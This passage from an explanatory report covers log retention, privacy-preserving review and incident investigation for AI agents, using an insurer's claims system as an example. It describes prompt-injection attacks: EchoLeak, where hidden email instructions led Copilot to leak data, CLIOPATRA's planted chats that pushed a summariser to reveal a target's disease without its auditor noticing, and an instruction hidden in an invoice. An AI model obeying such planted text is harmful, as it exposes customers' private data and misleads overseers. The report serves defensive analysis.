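Each hold needs an end date, and someone other than the reviewer should approve any extension. Otherwise, forgotten holds will gradually turn a six-month log into a permanent one.

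### Which records an agent investigation needs

The records in a full log differ widely in value and sensitivity. Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence about an AI agent into activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. The activity log should include the inputs and outputs of each component, because a fault may lie in a filter or in the code that passes messages to the model. It should also include the model's written reasoning (though this can mislead a reviewer), the time, the model version, and anonymised identifiers for the user and session.

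When an agent uses a tool, Ezell and colleagues want a record of what the agent did or tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after. At the insurer, this record would show whether the payment software blocked the $60,000 payment and what the agent tried next, while a log of successful payments would contain only the 12 payments of $5,000.

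Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public account explains what could happen but not why the model followed the instructions. To learn that, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and output, and a record of what Microsoft changed. If the insurer kept only its system's outputs, it would likewise be unable to explain why the system followed an instruction that a forger had hidden in an invoice.

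Investigators may also need to run the system again, and Ezell and colleagues propose giving them the same model version and software environment. Even with perfect logs, investigators can't do this if the vendor has withdrawn the model. The insurer should ask the vendor to keep each old version available for as long as the insurer keeps the logs of that version's decisions.

Because these records answer different questions, the insurer can keep them for different periods. The periods below are invented.

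| Record | Question it answers | Personal data | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inputs and the model's reasoning | Why did the system choose this queue? | A great deal | 6 months |
| Actions in the payment software, and its replies | What did the system do or try to do? | Account numbers and amounts | 12 months |
| Claim number, date, queue, form type and model version | Which other customers might the fault have affected? | Some | 18 months |
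| Changes to the model, prompts and tools | What changed just before the fault began? | Almost none | Life of the system |
| Monthly counts of claims and overrides | Has the rate changed? | None, if the groups are large | Indefinitely |

With these periods and the four-month average, about one event in five would be discovered after the insurer had deleted the full inputs but while it could still identify the customers. The insurer could then write to those customers and reopen their claims. It will often still have the claim file, because it needs the documents in case of a contract dispute, so the log can point to the photograph in that file instead of holding a second copy.

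The payment card industry's security standard similarly divides records by ease of access, requiring companies to keep audit logs for twelve months but to have only the latest three months immediately available. Security Magazine reports that a joint cybersecurity advisory also recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year and lists failing to preserve them among the common mistakes in responding to a breach.

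Developers have good reason to keep records of internal tests longer than records of customers' chats, because tests usually contain less personal data. Anthropic's scan of the 133 million exchanges on its feedback platforms depended on long storage, since the oldest exchanges were at least 11 months old when the filters were working again. But internal records can also contain sensitive data. The contractors who used those platforms could type anything into them, and when an agent breaks into another company during a test, the transcript may include that company's data. A developer should store such transcripts separately and restrict who can read them.

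Official rules are still vague about what to preserve. GovAI's September brief urged lawmakers to specify it. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has a practice called "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", but the guidance is voluntary and places this practice in the response stage, after detection. By then, a developer with a short window may have little to collect. The guidance also recommends single-use infrastructure for agents where possible, which is good for containment. However, a developer that discards the test environment after each run will lose the evidence with it unless it first copies the logs elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, still includes evidence collection among the areas for future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for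 AI.)

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That is ample time to study a known incident, but if nobody has noticed an incident, the developer may delete the transcript before anyone knows to keep it.

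### What AI developers keep

The large developers already combine a short default with longer periods for some conversations. These are the main terms that three of them published in 2025:

| Developer | Ordinary conversations | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days by default | Up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies, and five years for consumers who allow training |
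| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; normally 30 days for business traffic through its programming interface | Longer if the law or security requires it |
| Google (Gemini app) | 18 months by default, though users can change this | Up to three years if a human reviewer has read them, with the link to the account removed |

Anthropic's longest retention period for consumer data is for training, which improves the product, and its two-year period is for misuse. Neither helps much when the model has harmed a customer by mistake.

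Keeping flagged conversations longer is sensible, since they are few and more likely to matter, but it depends on the classifier that flags them. If the classifier misses a new kind of misuse, the developer deletes conversations involving it after 30 days, and a better classifier built the following year can't find them. A developer could reduce this problem by also keeping a small random sample of unflagged conversations for longer, with tight limits on who can read them.

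Ezell and colleagues would also keep logs longer when the risk is higher, even before anything has gone wrong. They suggest doing this when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases through a user's accounts, or views content related to weapons. This doesn't depend on a classifier recognising misconduct. The insurer could apply it by keeping the fast-payment log longer than the log for ordinary assessment, where a handler reads the claim anyway.

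Some business customers buy *zero data retention*, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs, with some exceptions. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may rule out a thorough investigation. They propose strict eligibility rules, reasoning that careful selection of customers would reduce misuse. That may be true of deliberate misuse, but a trustworthy customer's agent can still make mistakes.

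US prosecutors now have reason to examine these contracts. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told them to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo lists zero data retention among the choices prosecutors should test for reasonableness, given the risks of the use. Prosecutors should also ask whether the company kept other evidence, whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside firms, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

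The Department of Justice (2026) says its guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI, so it would cover both an insurer under federal investigation and the insurer's vendor. The memo's cover page, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, disclaims any new legal obligation and any required "recordkeeping procedure". But a company that hopes for credit for its compliance programme now has a reason to keep more logs.

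A company with customers in Europe and the United States may therefore have to justify keeping a record to a European regulator and not having one to an American prosecutor. Robinson's list of things to watch includes how retention choices made for privacy reasons are treated. The company could use the same document to answer both officials if it wrote the document before any incident and set out what it keeps, for how long, and which question each record is meant to answer.

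Such a plan can include zero retention at the vendor. If the insurer's claims include medical notes, it has good reason to want no copies on the vendor's servers, and it can keep its own log of what it sent, what came back and what the system did next. A system that pays claims every evening would be much harder to defend if neither company kept a log.

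## How to review often while reading little personal data

A reviewer sees personal data in a log, such as bank details, only after opening it. How much they see depends on how often reviews happen, how many records are opened in each review, and how much of each record a person reads. People who ask for "more review" rarely say which of these they want to increase.

The home insurer can review claims more often and still expose less personal data. A reviewer who reads 50 claims a month opens 600 files a year. A single annual review of 2,000 claims opens more than three times as many, and a fault that starts just after it can go unnoticed for a year.

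The easiest method is often to show the reviewer less of each file. To find out whether the system sends burst-pipe claims to the fraud investigators because the photographs are dark, a reviewer needs the photograph, the queue and the model version, so the software can hide the bank details and medical notes.

### Adding privacy to the interval formula

The formula for the best interval between periodic reviews, T = √(2c/(rh)), left out the loss of privacy. Suppose the insurer counts each opened file as a loss of p dollars to the customer. (In the earlier formula for imperfect reviews, p was the chance of finding a fault.) A review that opens n files then costs c + np, and the best interval is:

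T = √(2(c + np)/(rh))

As before, a review costs $20,000 in staff time, a hidden fault arises every two months, and each fault does $10,000 of harm a month.

| Files opened per review | Privacy cost per file | Total cost of a review | Best interval | Files opened per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0 | $20,000 | 2.8 months | 8,500 |
| 2,000 | $10 | $40,000 | 4 months | 6,000 |
| 200 | $10 | $22,000 | 3 months | 800 |

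Opening fewer files protects customers far more than waiting longer between reviews. A smaller review would also take less staff time, which would shorten the interval further. But it gives weaker evidence. If reviewers find no errors in 200 files, the error rate is probably below 1.5%, whereas if they find none in 2,000, it is probably below 0.15%.

The least certain number is p, because nobody knows how much harm, in dollars, a customer suffers when a stranger looks at photographs of their bedroom. If p is $100, the best interval for the 2,000-file review rises to more than nine months.

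### Rights are not prices

Many privacy lawyers would object to the whole calculation. If a reviewer reads someone's medical notes without good reason, a faster payment to another customer doesn't make up for it. Under the formula, the insurer could also read every file it holds, as long as the faults were expensive enough.

European data-protection law uses two tests instead of the sum. The *necessity* test is whether the insurer could achieve its purpose with less data. If 200 files would be enough, opening 2,000 fails the test, however small p is. The *proportionality* test is whether the purpose justifies the intrusion that remains. Reading 200 files with medical notes is easy to justify if the system may be paying strangers, but hard if it may be delaying payments by an hour.

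Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The claims system probably needs one because it makes automated decisions that significantly affect customers. In the assessment, the insurer must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The insurer should also include its reviews, since they use the same data again.

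Article 35 also requires the organisation to check, where necessary, that its practice still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. It sets no date for this check. A model starting to read medical notes would clearly trigger it, but an annual check would also catch gradual changes that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as the number of staff with access growing from four to 30.

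The formula is still useful for comparing review plans that pass both tests.

### Showing reviewers less

Random sampling spares the customers whose files nobody draws. It does nothing for the others, and it can miss rare faults.

Pseudonyms stop a reviewer from recognising a neighbour's name, but the reviewer may still recognise the neighbour's kitchen in a photograph. Masking can also hide the fault, because a reviewer who sees only asterisks can't tell that the system confused two account numbers. It is better for the software to replace each number with a consistent code, so that the reviewer can see that the invoice listed account A but the payment went to account B.

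*Staged access* means showing a reviewer counts first, then summaries, then full text, with a reason recorded at each step. Suppose a quarter's counts show that burst-pipe claims reach the fraud investigators twice as often as usual. The reviewer asks for one-line summaries of the 40 claims involved, sees that 25 mention a dark photograph, and reads ten of those in full, out of 3,000 files. This method misses faults that don't show up in the counts. For example, if the log doesn't record which claims are handwritten, the counts can't show that those claims wait longer.

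Counts can also reveal information about individuals. If a report sorts 100 conversations into three categories and puts 70 in one and 29 in another, readers can work out that the third contains a single conversation.

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

The best-documented system for automated summaries is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

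1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
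4. A larger model reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. A model sorts the clusters into broader categories for an analyst to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so an insurer could afford to run something similar every week. But under the GDPR, software that reads a file is processing personal data even if no person sees the result, so the necessity test still applies.

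To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, and 84% of a second set about harmful subjects. To test privacy, the researchers had an AI auditor rate material from 5,000 real conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

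The privacy result depends on the auditor's accuracy. The auditor judged about 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the examples that should fail by inserting invented private details into clean descriptions. An inserted name is probably easier to spot than a combination of ordinary facts that happens to identify one person.

Anthropic has also used Clio to review another AI system's past decisions. Anthropic's safety classifiers flag harmful conversations, and a separate model rated how concerning 500,000 conversations were. Staff looked for clusters where the two disagreed and found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The insurer could compare its fraud queue with a second model's ratings in the same way to learn, before anyone opened a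 file, which types of claim to examine.

When Anthropic looks for deliberate abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one such search, staff found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

### Mistakes that nobody can check

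In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only aggregated results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

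Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Anthropic withheld one entire set of results from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the tool. According to the appendix, about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations also cover several topics, but each goes into only one cluster.

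The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read in full. Some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic, which is less casual. The insurer can check for this kind of failure more easily, because its reviewers may open files when they have a good reason. Each quarter, they could read 50 full claims and compare them with their automated summaries. If the summaries leave out something important in five of the 50, the insurer shouldn't rely on the summaries of the other 2,950.

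### Counting harms that users don't report

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for an ongoing problem by estimating how often Claude might distort a user's beliefs, take over moral judgements, or script personal decisions such as what to text a partner. The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and Clio's method grouped descriptions of what had happened.

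About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. A reviewer choosing at random would have to read about 13,000 private conversations to find ten of these.

The ratings are less precise than that percentage suggests. The screening step missed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure treats a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. The method is probably better for tracking large changes than for measuring the true rate.

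In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, so complaints would be a poor trigger for reviewing this kind of harm. An alarm that responds to changes in the rate of such conversations, as Gomez and colleagues propose, would work better, and staff can watch that rate without opening any conversations.

OpenAI used fixed labels in its own large study of ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that automated tools sorted the messages and researchers read none of them. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that the researchers worked in a secure environment that accepted only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. Fixed labels are less likely than free-text descriptions to let private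 details into the results, but they can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought to list.

### An attack on Clio

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* how an outsider might extract a secret from such a system. They built their own copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 public chats plus an invented medical chat from a target user. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

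The attacker planted 49 chats that mentioned the known facts, so that Clio would group them with the target's chat in a cluster of 50, the minimum size. The planted chats also contained hidden instructions telling the summarising model to name the disease. With Claude models, the best version of the attack succeeded for 39% of targets. An AI model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22%.

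With 100,000 chats in the system, the attack extracted the disease for only 2% of targets, even when the attacker knew five symptoms, though every answer it gave was correct. In tests with four families of models, the attack exposed the disease in 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditor, Clio's final check, flagged none of them.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but highly impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations. If it samples one in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send conversations in bulk.

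Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results. In two weeks they identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. The audit is reassuring about the risk from people who only read the published results, but Annamalai and colleagues are right that it didn't test for attackers who plant chats.

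The insurer has less to fear from this attack, because few people will file 49 false claims to learn about a neighbour's illness. It should worry more about a forger who hides an instruction in an invoice to make the summariser describe the claim as routine. Reading some full files at random also partly defends against that.

### What differential privacy costs

*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee, whereas Clio relies on instructions to a model. Software adds random noise to the results so that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε (about 2.7 when ε = 1), apart from a tiny allowance. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The noise does no harm to a count of 700 claims, which might come out as 699 or 702, but it can distort a count of three, which might come out as one or five.

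In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee. At its weakest privacy setting, the system covered 72% of the topics that a version without the guarantee found, and at its strictest, 8%. The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so someone with 100 conversations gets less protection than someone with one.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on this system at ε = 25, where the factor is about 72 billion and the formal guarantee is very weak. Even so, with Claude models, the attack's share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48%.

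A newer method, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), recovers some of the lost detail. It uses a model to suggest categories that the noise may have hidden, then releases an artificial table with roughly the same patterns as the real data. On questions about WildChat with definite answers, it beat the best earlier method by 12.7 percentage points on average. Analysts have to write their questions first, so the method suits a scheduled check better than a search for unknown faults.

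Differential privacy would help the insurer share results with its vendor or a regulator. It is unsuitable for finding customers who are owed money, because it is designed to hide whether any one customer is in the data.

### A fault that grouping hides

If the insurer hides every group smaller than 50, the brand of invoice that appears in only 15 claims a quarter disappears from the report, even if the system misreads a fifth of them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, including a single example of extreme misuse.

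The insurer could set different minimum group sizes for different readers. This is better than adding up claims for ten months until the group reaches 50, because about ten customers would have a misread invoice in that time. A minimum of 50 or 100 makes sense for results that leave the company. An internal reviewer, who has a duty of confidentiality and could open the files anyway, can see much smaller groups. For the most serious faults, such as payments to strangers, the software should alert that reviewer to a single case.

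### Discrimination without ethnicity data

Suppose the insurer suspects that its system sends customers from ethnic minorities to the fraud investigators more often than other customers. The insurer doesn't record ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts such data more tightly than most personal data.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, in the 2024 text, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Household claims are not on the Act's high-risk list, so this permission would not cover the insurer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending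 the permission to other systems and to organisations that use them, so the insurer's lawyers need to check the Act as amended in 2026. British law has a separate exception for monitoring equal treatment, provided the organisation does not use the data to make decisions about individuals.

The insurer can learn a lot before it needs any of these permissions. It could run 300 old claims through a test copy of the system twice, changing only the customer's name, and count how many move to a different queue. This requires no information about any customer's ethnicity, but it would miss discrimination that works through postcodes or handwriting. Comparing each postcode's waiting times with its census figures would catch some of that, though the people who made claims may differ from their area's average.

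The ICO treats a deliberate guess at a customer's ethnicity from their surname as sensitive data too, so guessing does not avoid the law. If the first two tests suggest a problem, the insurer could run a voluntary customer survey and have an outside body match the answers to queues and return only totals. In 2022, Black homeowners sued the US insurer State Farm, alleging that its claims process treated them with more suspicion than white customers. They relied partly on a survey of about 800 homeowners. People with a grievance may be more likely to reply to a survey, which would bias the results.

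### Staff whose overrides are under review

The log also holds personal data about the handlers. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a case about an employer who read a worker's messages, the European Court of Human Rights said courts should check, among other things, whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

If five handlers make 20 overrides a month between them, an average of four each, chance alone will give one of them nine or more in about one month out of 20. A manager who sees the counts listed by name may conclude that that handler is careless or difficult. The others may then override the system less often, and the insurer would lose one of its best sources of corrections.

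The reviewer should therefore see the claim and the reason for the override, but not the handler's name. If several doubtful overrides share the same handler code, someone outside the handler's line of management can look up the name. In a small team, colleagues will recognise each other's cases even without names. The insurer should tell handlers in advance what reviewers can see, and promise not to use routine reviews to rate anyone's performance.

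### How deep each trigger should go

The more specific the reason for suspecting a particular file, the easier it is to justify reading all of it.

| Trigger | What the reviewer sees first | What justifies going further | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential event | The full file of each customer directly affected | Signs that the fault affected others | Relevant parts of files that may share the fault |
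| Successful appeal | The full file of that claim | A reason that could apply elsewhere | Relevant parts of about 30 related files |
| Unusual number of overrides | Counts by claim type and model version | One group stands out | A sample of files from that group, without handlers' names |
| Run of near misses | Payment records, with codes for account numbers | A form, invoice or model version in common | The files behind those near misses |
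| Date in the calendar | Counts and automated summaries of all claims | No further reason needed for a small sample fixed in advance | About 50 random files, with irrelevant details hidden |

Customers who have won an appeal will expect someone to read their files again, but customers whose claims went smoothly have no reason to, so a routine scheduled review justifies opening only a few files. Reviewers still need to open some, because they can't check the counts and summaries without reading the files behind them.

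Before moving to more detailed data, the reviewer should record the question that the current level of detail can't answer. Someone else can read a few of these entries every quarter. If the recorded reason is always "to be thorough", the reviewer is probably opening too many files. When money is about to go to a stranger, the reviewer should open the file first and record the reason later that day.
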